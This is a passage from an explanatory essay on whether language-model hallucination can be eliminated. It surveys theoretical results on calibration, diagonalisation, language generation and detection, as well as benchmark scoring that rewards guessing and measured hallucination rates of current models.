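All these minimum error rates subtract a term for miscalibration, δ, so they don't constrain a model whose δ is large. Kalai and colleagues conclude that post-trained models, which they call "aligned", "should not hallucinate and hence should be poorly calibrated". The table illustrates this with three models in the 100-person example. All three give the correct birthdays for the same 80 people and differ only in how they handle the other 20.

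| | Spreads its guesses over all dates | Always names the same wrong date for a given person | Says "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassification rate | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| δ | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Lowest error rate that Theorem 1 allows | 19.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Actual error rate | 19.9% | 20% | 0% |

The third model is poorly calibrated only in the sense that it outputs "I don't know", which never appears in the source. It has no more information than the first model, but all its outputs are valid. The second model has the same δ as the third but makes slightly more errors than the first, so miscalibration makes it possible to avoid errors but doesn't ensure it.

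Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested real assistants and found that post-training itself caused most of the models' loss of calibration, about 13 percentage points, while the chat format added fewer than 3. These models had become overconfident, which makes them more like the second model than the third, so their poor calibration isn't a sign that they hallucinate less.

Poor calibration is not a sign that a model hallucinates more. As Kalai and colleagues point out, a model that always answers correctly but reports 0% confidence has the worst possible calibration and never hallucinates.

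Kalai and Vempala stress that their theorem doesn't show that hallucination is inevitable. As a counterexample, the preprint describes a program that has a calculator and a database of answers to a fixed set of questions, and that responds "I don't know" to everything else. In a December 2025 talk on the work of Kalai and colleagues, Vempala said that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero.

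In practice, assistants still guess. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for. It can stand for the Production Guild of Great Britain, but all three assistants made up an answer, such as "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth". Kalai and colleagues mainly blame tests that give no credit for "I don't know", because developers use the scores to choose between models.

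### Whether everything new is a hallucination

These theorems support part of the view that all language model output is hallucination. The same training objective produces both true and false statements, and it produces false ones even when the training text has no errors and training goes as planned.

But the theorems also depend on a distinction between valid texts and errors, which the all-output view discards by calling both hallucination. With that distinction, they predict that a calibrated model will often be wrong about one-off details, and they give no reason to expect errors about capital cities. They show which kinds of statement deserve more suspicion, though not whether a particular sentence is false.

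Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove a result that seems closer to the all-output view. Under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, any model that makes statements absent from its training text almost certainly hallucinates, whether or not it is calibrated. For birthdays, on average at least 99.7% of the probability a model assigns to unseen statements goes to false ones, and this share doesn't shrink as the training text grows. The second model in the table, for example, is miscalibrated and still makes claims about people it knows nothing about.

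The result depends on assuming that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. In this framework, a statement also counts as a fact only if the source contains it, so a model trained on Wikipedia would be hallucinating if it wrote a true sentence that isn't in Wikipedia. Das and Srivastava tested their idea with simple models trained on 2,350 customer reviews and found that those that wrote more new text also hallucinated more. However, they counted a text as a hallucination if it couldn't pass for a review, which measures coherence more than truth.

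The assumption is reasonable for birthdays but not for facts that follow rules. Kalai and Vempala give the example 17 < 124,398, which may never have appeared in print. A model that has learned to compare numbers can still state it correctly, and there is no statistical reason for it to make a mistake. An invented book title is just as new, but nothing in the training text makes it likely that such a book exists.

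## Proofs that hallucination cannot be eliminated

The minimum error rates that Kalai and colleagues derive apply only to calibrated models. Other proofs cover every language model, however it is trained. Many come from computability theory, which studies what programs can and can't do, and people often cite them to argue that hallucination is mathematically inevitable. What these proofs establish depends on whether the model has to answer every question and on how the correct answers are chosen.

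### The diagonal argument

*Hallucination is Inevitable*, by Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, compares a model *h* with a function *f* that gives the one correct output for every input *s*. The model can be any program that eventually produces an output for every input, and it learns from examples of inputs paired with their correct outputs. It hallucinates with respect to *f* if, at every stage of its training, h(s) differs from f(s) for at least one of the infinitely many inputs.

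The proof uses diagonalisation, a method that the mathematician Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. The table shows invented answers from three models to three questions that each call for a number.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **6** | 7 | 1 |
| Model B | 6 | **4** | 9 |
| Model C | 7 | 4 | **3** |
| *f* that makes each model wrong at least once | 7 | 5 | 4 |
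| *f* that makes each model wrong from some question onwards | 7 | 8 | 10 |

To make each model wrong at least once, we set the correct answers by adding 1 to each bold answer on the diagonal. Model A is then wrong about question 1, model B about question 2 and model C about question 3. Model C is right about question 1, but it still counts as hallucinating because of question 3.

The bottom row uses a different rule. The correct answer to question 1 is one more than model A's answer, the correct answer to question 2 is one more than the larger of A's and B's answers, and so on. With infinitely many models and questions, A is wrong about every question, B from question 2 onwards and C from question 3 onwards, so each model makes infinitely many errors.

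The real proof applies to any infinite list of models that a program can generate. Such a list can include every model whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. According to the paper, this covers all existing language models. Each stage of a model's training has its own row, so further training only moves the model to another row, where its output also differs from *f*.

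The construction doesn't depend on what the questions mean. If question 2 asked how many sides a square has, model B's answer of 4 would be right in our world, but the correct answer under *f* would be 5. So the theorem shows that every model on the list would get something wrong under some possible set of correct answers, but not that those answers are correct in our world. Since *f* is computable, some program that isn't on the list answers every question correctly according to *f*.

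Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli extend the result to real models on the grounds that their formal world is part of the real one. This only works if there are real questions that models can't answer, and the paper gives some examples. One is listing every string of *n* letters from a two-letter alphabet, which takes at least 2ⁿ steps, or over a trillion when *n* is 40. A model whose running time grows more slowly than that will fail once *n* is large enough.

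*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) adds an argument from the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop running. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer this correctly in every case. If a model that had to answer yes or no were wrong in only finitely many cases, adding a table of the right answers to those cases would produce a program that solves the halting problem. Since that is impossible, the model must make infinitely many errors. Nobody has chosen the correct answers here to defeat the model, but it still has to say yes or no.

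The diagonal argument proves less if models can decline to answer. *Hallucination is Inevitable* formally defines hallucination so that "I don't know" is one whenever *f* gives a different output. But the paper's discussion accepts that a model can refuse questions. The argument then applies only to questions that the model answers and that are outside its training examples.

The paper also says its theorem about individual models doesn't apply to a model that gets information about *f* from a source outside its training, such as a database. Such a model's answers can change whenever *f* does, so nobody can fill in the table first and choose *f* afterwards.

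### Infinitely many errors, but rare ones

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, prove a stronger diagonal theorem, which shows that there is a single set of correct answers that no computable model can get entirely right. They argue that such theorems can't explain the errors people see in practice, because a model can make infinitely many errors that hardly ever come up.

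Suppose half of all users ask question 1, a quarter ask question 2, an eighth ask question 3, and so on. A model that is wrong about every question from the 21st onwards makes infinitely many errors, but only about one user in a million gets a wrong answer.

Suzuki and colleagues allow each input to have several acceptable outputs and define the hallucination probability as the chance that the model's output for a random input isn't acceptable. They prove that a suitable training method can almost certainly bring this probability as close to zero as anyone wants, under these conditions:

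- The training inputs are a random sample from the same distribution as the inputs the model will later receive.
- Every output in the training data is acceptable.
- There is enough training data. Saying in advance how much is enough also requires some knowledge of how long the inputs tend to be.

The method in the proof memorises every training question with its answer and returns an empty output for anything else. There are only finitely many short inputs, so a large enough sample includes nearly all the common ones, and very long inputs are rare. But the data required grows exponentially with input length. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10²⁸ possible strings of 20 characters.

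They also prove that no method can avoid this growth in the worst case without further assumptions about the language or the correct answers. They don't think real models need anything like this much data, because real text has regularities that a model can use.

The result is a good reply to the diagonal argument. If a real model often makes mistakes, the cause must lie in its data or algorithms, including limits on computation. But the result doesn't show that anyone could collect enough data. The memorising method could reliably answer a question about Mirela Tosk's birthday only if the training data included that question with a correct answer.

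*No Free Lunch* (Wu, Grama and Szpankowski, 2024) proves that a generative model can't learn to avoid hallucination from training data alone, even if all the data is true and the model has only two hypotheses to choose between. It also needs built-in assumptions that fit the facts.

### When new questions differ from the training data

In *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, Bowen Xu (2025) objects to the condition that later inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs, because an intelligent system has to deal with new situations and tasks where past regularities may not hold. Xu uses Bertrand Russell's example of a turkey that gets food at the same time every day and expects this to continue, until the farmer kills it.

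Bowen Xu distinguishes three sources of error. First, an answer may be outdated because the world has changed, as when someone names a former capital of China instead of Beijing. Xu doesn't call this hallucination. Second, a model may contradict a fact in its training data, an error that further training can correct. Third, a model may generalize incorrectly from what it has learned to a new case. Xu considers this third kind of error inevitable because no finite experience can guarantee correct answers about every future case.

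This is a philosophical argument rather than a theorem. It shows that a learner has no guarantee of being right about new cases, but not that errors must occur. For example, Russell's turkey would have been right every day of its life if its farm had never slaughtered turkeys.

Xu also argues that abstention doesn't solve the problem. A system that has learned that 1 + 1 = 2 and that doubling a number means adding it to itself should be able to work out 1 × 2 instead of saying "I don't know". This is a good objection to abstaining on everything new, but a system could work out 1 × 2 and still decline to guess a stranger's birthday.

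Xu also criticises the diagonal argument for assuming infinitely many inputs. Real inputs have a limited length, so a training set could in theory include all of them. This is far from practical, because there are too many possible strings even at a length of 20 characters.

### How much a system that never errs can answer

A system can avoid all errors by always abstaining, so Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability*, asks how many questions a system can answer without making a mistake. In this paper, a system can answer "yes", answer "no" or abstain, and a hallucination is a wrong "yes" or "no".

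The main example is a formal theory of arithmetic. It can prove some sentences and refute others, but the logician Kurt Gödel showed that it leaves some undecided. Suppose we want a program that outputs "yes" for every provable sentence and "no" for every refutable one, and may abstain on the rest.

A program can search through all possible proofs in a theory until it finds a proof or refutation of a given sentence. It never makes a mistake, and it eventually answers every question the theory settles, but it runs for ever on an undecided sentence. A program that must always stop needs a rule for giving up, and a simple time limit would cut off some long proofs. Imamura uses a classical theorem to show that, whatever the rule, a program that always stops and never makes a mistake must abstain on some sentences that the theory settles.

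*On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI* (2024) includes the related result that an AI can avoid hallucination if it is allowed to run forever on some inputs. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) explains the negative half of the result, which is that a system that always answers and treats different wordings of a question consistently will hallucinate infinitely often on some classes of problem, including one in basic arithmetic. The remedy is a function that returns "I don't know" on the right inputs. The 2026 paper notes that the 2024 paper doesn't claim that practical methods, such as abstaining below a confidence threshold, provide that function.

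These limits don't apply to every subject. Arithmetic with addition but no multiplication is decidable, so a program could in principle determine correctly whether any sentence in it is true. However, *Hallucination is Inevitable* notes that the time needed grows as an exponential of an exponential, so a program with a time limit would still have to abstain on some sentences. A short list of facts is enough to answer every question about capital cities. Imamura stresses that the theorem concerns the worst case in formal subjects and doesn't estimate how often real models make mistakes.

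### Generating true statements from examples

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, study a generator that receives no questions. A "language" here is any set of strings, such as all true statements. An opponent secretly picks one language from a list that the generator also has, then reveals its strings one at a time. After each one, the generator must produce a string it hasn't seen, and it hallucinates if that string is outside the chosen language. They prove that for any countable list (one whose items can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on), some method hallucinates only finitely many times.

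Suppose the candidate languages are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on. If the opponent reveals 12, 20 and 8, the language could be the multiples of 1, 2 or 4. The generator can answer 16, which belongs to all three, without identifying the language the opponent chose. This works only because the generator can choose which number to give. If someone asked whether 6 belonged to the language, it would have to guess or abstain, as a chatbot does when a user asks for someone's birthday.

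A generator can also avoid hallucination by producing too narrow a range of outputs. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, give the extreme example of a model that only ever outputs "I am a language model". *PAC Learning to Sample* (2026) similarly notes that memorising the training examples avoids hallucination but loses all breadth.

Kalavasis and colleagues therefore require that, as the training data grows, the generator becomes able to produce every unseen string in the language and nothing outside it. They prove that, for most collections of languages, this is impossible for a large class of generators, including models that predict one token at a time. If the training data also contains strings labelled as outside the language, the requirement can be met for every countable collection. They take this as a theoretical reason to give models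 examples of errors in post-training.

*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, July 2026) allows infinitely many errors and measures the share of outputs that are wrong in the long run. A generator that is wrong only at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on makes infinitely many errors, but only 1,000 in the first million steps, and the share keeps falling towards zero. The paper proves that for some collections, a generator can achieve a long-run error rate of zero, but no generator can guarantee that its errors will eventually stop. For any rate above zero, up to 100%, there is also a collection for which no generator can guarantee a lower rate.

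For some collections, an opponent can prevent a generator from ever being right. If the collection contains every infinite set of strings, the opponent can leave out whatever the generator produces. This is much like choosing *f* to contradict the models in the diagonal argument. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem doesn't cover this collection, because no numbered list can hold all its sets. The lowest possible error rate therefore depends on which worlds the learner has to consider possible at the start.

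Allowing occasional errors can also help a generator produce more of a language. Ganju, McVoy and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation*, rank strings by plausibility and set a deadline for each. They construct a collection of languages for which an opponent can force any generator that eventually stops making errors to miss nearly all the deadlines over some long stretches of the ranking, however late the deadlines are. But if the deadlines grow fast enough, a generator whose error rate falls gradually to zero can produce half of the language on time. No generator can guarantee more than half, because the opponent can reveal the other half first.

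### Detecting hallucination from examples

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, apply the same framework to detection. A detector sees true statements one at a time and can check whether the model can produce any given statement. It must eventually settle on the correct answer to whether the model can produce anything false. They prove that this is possible exactly when the detector could work out the whole language from the examples, which is impossible for most collections of languages.

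Detection is impossible, for example, if the candidate languages are {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on, along with the set of all positive whole numbers, and the model can produce any positive whole number. The opponent keeps showing 1 until the detector reports a hallucination, which it eventually has to do because the language might be just {1}. The opponent then does the same with 2, 3 and so on. Every number eventually appears, so the language is the set of all positive whole numbers and the model never hallucinates, but the detector reports a hallucination infinitely many times.

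Karbasi and colleagues give an example of an impossible case that is in fact solvable. The possible languages in it are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on. If the language is the multiples of 6, then 6 itself eventually appears, and from then on it is the largest number that divides all the examples. By their theorem, a detector therefore exists.

Labelled errors make detection possible for every countable collection. If the detector sees every possible statement marked true or false, it only has to watch for a false one that the model can produce. But this may take a very long time, and Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labels the detector needs. Bowen Xu objects that a detector trained on a limited set of labels will misjudge some new cases. The theorem also concerns whether a model ever hallucinates, while a user usually wants to know whether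 a particular answer is false.

### What counts as hallucination in the theorems

The table compares the theorems, along with Bowen Xu's informal argument.

| Source | What counts as hallucination | Is abstention allowed? | Worst case or average? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Hallucination is Inevitable* | any difference from *f* | not in the formal definition | worst case | for every model, some *f* makes it wrong infinitely often |
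| Suzuki and colleagues | an unacceptable output | only where "I don't know" is acceptable | average over inputs, whatever the correct answers are | enough good data can make errors as rare as desired |
| Bowen Xu | contradicting the training data or generalising wrongly | yes, but not for everything new | neither | no learner is guaranteed to be right about new cases |
| Imamura | a wrong "yes" or "no" | yes | worst case | in some subjects, avoiding all errors means leaving some answerable questions unanswered |
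| Kleinberg and Mullainathan | a string outside the language | no, but the generator chooses what to say | worst case | errors can stop for any countable list of languages |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | a string outside the language | no, but the generator chooses what to say | worst case over languages, with random examples | covering the whole language usually requires errors, unless training includes labelled errors |
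| Panigrahi and colleagues | a string outside the language | no, but the generator chooses what to say | long-run error rate in the worst case | the lowest possible rate depends on the collection |
| Karbasi and colleagues | being able to produce a string outside the language | no, the detector must always give a verdict | worst case | detection is usually impossible without labelled errors |

Like the bounds for calibrated models, all of these results distinguish correct outputs from incorrect ones. They therefore assume the failure view, and none of them supports the claim that all output is hallucination. Some support the separate claim that errors can't be eliminated, but only under the conditions in the table.

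*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (Karpowicz, 2025) comes closest to an exception because it defines hallucination as excess confidence, which can accompany a correct answer. It treats the parts of a network as bidders competing to influence the answer. When they compete over the same fact, no way of combining them can simultaneously report their knowledge truthfully, avoid adding unsupported confidence, keep every relevant part involved and give the best available answer. In two of the three versions of the theorem, this conflict arises only under certain conditions. In the version for transformers, the combined answer always receives more confidence than the parts supplied, so the result covers "Paris" as well as "14 March".

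Suppose two parts of a network each give "Paris" a probability of 73% and the only alternative 27%. Adding their scores, as a transformer does, raises the probability of "Paris" to 88%. But the extra confidence may be justified, because two independent witnesses who agree are better evidence than either alone. Karpowicz also says that the amount of extra confidence depends on how one divides up the network, and that it doesn't by itself show whether an answer lacks support.

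## How far falsehoods can be reduced in practice

According to the proofs about unavoidable errors, a model can avoid all errors only by declining to answer some questions, including some answerable ones. The practical question is how many right answers it gives up for each wrong one it avoids. Kalai and colleagues argue in OpenAI's account of their research that hallucinations are not inevitable, because language models can abstain when uncertain. They don't expect better knowledge alone to eliminate hallucinations. Some questions have no answer that anyone could find, and a model that always answers will get most of those wrong, whatever its size.

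### Two models that know about as much

Their main evidence is the SimpleQA comparison described earlier. The last three rows of the table follow from those results.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Right, as a share of questions answered | 46% | 24% |
| Marks per 100 questions if errors cost nothing | 22 | 24 |
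| Marks per 100 questions if each error costs one mark | −4 | −51 |

A penalty of a twentieth of a mark for each wrong answer is enough to put the newer model ahead. With a penalty of a full mark, both models would have scored higher by leaving every question blank.

In the Nature article, Kalai and colleagues repeated the comparison and added a condition in which they told the models that only correct answers earned credit and that they should guess if unsure. GPT-5-mini had declined 63% of the questions without this instruction, but declined fewer than 2% with it. Its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, just above the 20.2% scored by the older o4-mini, while its error rate rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. o4-mini's lead in accuracy had therefore come from guessing. When it was not told to guess, GPT-5-mini gave up about 6 right answers per 100 questions but avoided about 56 wrong ones.

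### Why accuracy scores favour guessing

As on the test in Alexander's comparison, a model can score better by guessing whenever a wrong answer scores the same as "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that only one, WildBench, gives any credit for admitting uncertainty. Even under WildBench's grading instructions, a fair answer with some hallucinations could score 5 or 6 points out of 10, higher than the 3 or 4 that "I don't know" could receive.

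A change that prevents many errors but loses a few right answers can look like a step backwards to developers who rely on benchmark scores that reward guessing. OpenAI argues that adding one more hallucination test would make little difference when hundreds of other tests reward guessing. This plausibly explains why assistants still guess, though the article doesn't measure how much benchmark scores influence developers' decisions.

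The earlier calculation for the zoology exam, where a wrong answer cost 0.3 marks, works for any penalty. If a wrong answer costs *L* marks, a test-taker with probability *p* of being right gains on average

p − L(1 − p)

by answering, compared with zero for abstaining. This is positive only when

p > L/(1 + L)

With no penalty, the threshold is zero and guessing is always the better choice. A penalty of 1 mark raises the threshold to 50%, 3 marks to 75% and 9 marks to 90%. The best guess at Mirela Tosk's birthday has a probability of about 0.006 of being right, so "I don't know" is the better answer if the penalty is above about 0.006 marks.

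No single penalty for wrong answers suits every use. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift. They therefore propose "open rubric" tests, which state the penalty in the question. A model can then guess when there is no penalty and decline to answer when the penalty is high, as students do when they know how an exam is marked.

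### Stating the penalty in the question

To see how this would affect developers' choices, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple way of reducing hallucination on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. A model answered each question twice, then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they were, it gave the first answer, and if not, it said "I don't know". The table compares four models with and without this check. The error rates follow from the published scores, because the score with a penalty of 1 is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones.

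| | Accuracy, no rubric | Errors, no rubric | Accuracy, rubric with no penalty | Score, rubric with a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.28 → 0.09 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.44 → 0.14 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.47 → 0.15 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.30 → 0.20 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

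Without a rubric, the check removed about two-thirds of the first three models' errors and a third of Claude's. But it also lowered all four models' accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With a rubric, the check improved every model's score, whether or not there was a penalty.

The two accuracy columns, however, test slightly different procedures. When the rubric set no penalty, abstaining had no benefit, so the model picked the better of its two answers instead. The rise from 0.71 to 0.73 therefore shows that a model given the rubric can use a second answer to improve its guess when the rubric rewards guessing, not that it can abstain without losing accuracy.

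The check also misses errors that a model repeats, and more abstention won't easily remove them. The 9% of questions that Gemini 3 Pro still got wrong are ones where it judged its two answers consistent. A model that confidently names Chicago as Obama's birthplace would probably do so twice. The models also adjusted poorly to high stakes. They generally abstained more as the penalty rose, but with penalties of 3 and 9 marks, all four scored below zero without the check, which is worse than if they had abstained on every question.

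Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users seldom state a penalty for wrong answers when they ask a question, so ordinary tests are closer to real use in that respect. Their marking also has only three categories, with no place for a hedged answer such as "I would guess 14 March".

### How often current models guess

Most of the models in that experiment are now about a year old or older. More recent figures come from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, it has 3,000 questions, and models answer them without tools, so they have to rely on parametric knowledge. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

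wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + abstentions)

This formula leaves out right answers, so the rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining when it fails to give the right one, not the share of all its answers that are false. A model that got 90 questions right and 10 wrong would have a rate of 100%. A model that got 10 right and 30 wrong and declined 60 would have a rate of 33%, despite making three times as many errors.

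In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the second-highest accuracy of any model. If it got two-thirds of the questions right, it would have answered about 20% of them wrongly. The table shows three other leading models, with rates from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), published in late October. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so readers can work out the approximate accuracy of Claude Opus 5.5.

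| | Hallucination rate | Right | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | about 65% | about 17% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58% | about 5% | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48% | about 2% | 46 |

Which of these models is best depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. With no penalty, Claude Opus 5.5 comes first. Gemini 4 Carbon overtakes it once a wrong answer loses more than about 0.6 marks, and Argon overtakes Carbon at a penalty of roughly 4 marks. Argon states the fewest falsehoods, but it fails to give the right answer to about half the questions.

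A low rate doesn't require much knowledge. On an earlier version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* test, a very small model called MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest listed rate, 1%. Kalai and colleagues had similarly pointed out that a model that knows no Māori can decline questions in it, whereas one that knows a little has to judge when its answer is good enough.

These rates also depend heavily on the questions, so a rate means little without knowing the questions and formula used. In September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported a rate of 15% for Argon. For the October version of the test, the firm dropped questions that had become too easy or were public, added new ones and corrected faulty ones. Argon's rate fell to 4%, while GPT-6 Astra's barely changed, from 51% to 50%. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI's launch announcement gave a far lower rate for GPT-6 Astra,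 first 4.2% and, later the same day, 2%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of the model's performance.

Results on a fixed set of questions are better evidence of progress. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched its test in November 2025, it reported that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. The best net score was 4.8, and by September 2026 the best score on the same version was 44. Part of that rise came from improved factual recall, and GPT-6 Astra's tendency to guess remained largely unchanged.

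*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* examines that habit more directly, with 3,000 questions whose answers models should be unable, or very unlikely, to know. Some are about invented entities or events after the model's training, and others ask for obscure facts or for a value missing from a supplied document. The paper's score combines how often a model declines or hedges, how often it avoids a flat falsehood, and how well its stated confidence matches its accuracy. Scores for 14 models ranged from 0.31 to 0.81, where 1 is best. Nearly all of the models were very good at finding facts that a document did contain, so reading ability doesn't explain the differences in how they treated questions they couldn't answer.

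### What web search adds

A model that abstains avoids giving a false answer but does not supply a true one. A search tool can supply what is missing, so it should help most where a model lacks information that a good source contains. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (November 2026) tested five Qwen3 models on detecting, locating and correcting hallucinations in text. Search results improved performance on all three tasks and reduced the number of "uncertain" verdicts. Strong models gained only a little and weak ones gained more, but some weak models with search still did worse than the best models without it, partly because they used the retrieved pages poorly.

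Having fewer uncertain verdicts helps only if the search results are good. They can be incomplete or irrelevant, and a model that would otherwise have said "I don't know" may rely on them anyway.

With search, an assistant can also make a new kind of error, citing a page that doesn't support its claim. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 950 questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and computer code, each of which opened a longer conversation. The models had to cite a source for every factual claim, and an automated judge fetched the sources, including full PDFs, to check whether they supported the claims. The best system, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, still had a hallucination rate of about 30%. Cited sources still often failed to support the claims, and early mistakes led to further ones later in the conversation.

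That figure isn't an estimate for ordinary use today, because Fan and colleagues made the test hard on purpose and Anthropic has released much stronger models since. They also judged claims by whether a source supported them, so a true claim with the wrong citation counts against the model.

Programs can easily catch some citation errors. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) describes a check for invented web addresses that requests each address and accepts those that return a page. The check doesn't treat an address as invented if the failed request is weak evidence that the page never existed. A working link shows only that the page exists, so someone still has to read it to find out whether it supports the claim.

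Even with a very good search tool, a model would state some falsehoods. Its sources may be wrong, it may misreport them, or it may be so confident of a false answer that it doesn't search. And if nobody has published Mirela Tosk's birthday, the search will find nothing and the model will again have to choose between guessing and abstaining.

### A model that never states a falsehood

Suppose developers got rid of all these errors and produced an assistant that never stated a falsehood but still answered most questions. On the failure view, with the world as the standard, it would have stopped hallucinating, whether through better knowledge, web search or well-judged abstention. If the standard were a supplied document instead, it could still hallucinate by adding true details that the document doesn't contain.

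On the all-output view, a model that never made a false statement would still be hallucinating every answer. That position is consistent, but "hallucination" would then no longer be a reason to distrust an answer. Defenders could reply that a perfect record so far doesn't guarantee the next answer, but the same is true of an encyclopaedia that has never contained an error, and people don't call its articles hallucinations.

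Supporters of the indifference view wouldn't have to change their minds either, but they would have to explain why an indifferent system was always right. Luck couldn't explain this over millions of questions, so something would have to connect the answers to the facts.

The kind of connection would determine when the assistant was likely to fail. Stored facts go out of date and search results can be wrong, but an assistant that recognised when its information was unreliable could avoid both kinds of error by declining to answer. Hicks and colleagues could still deny that it cared about the truth, but they could no longer say it tracked the truth only incidentally.
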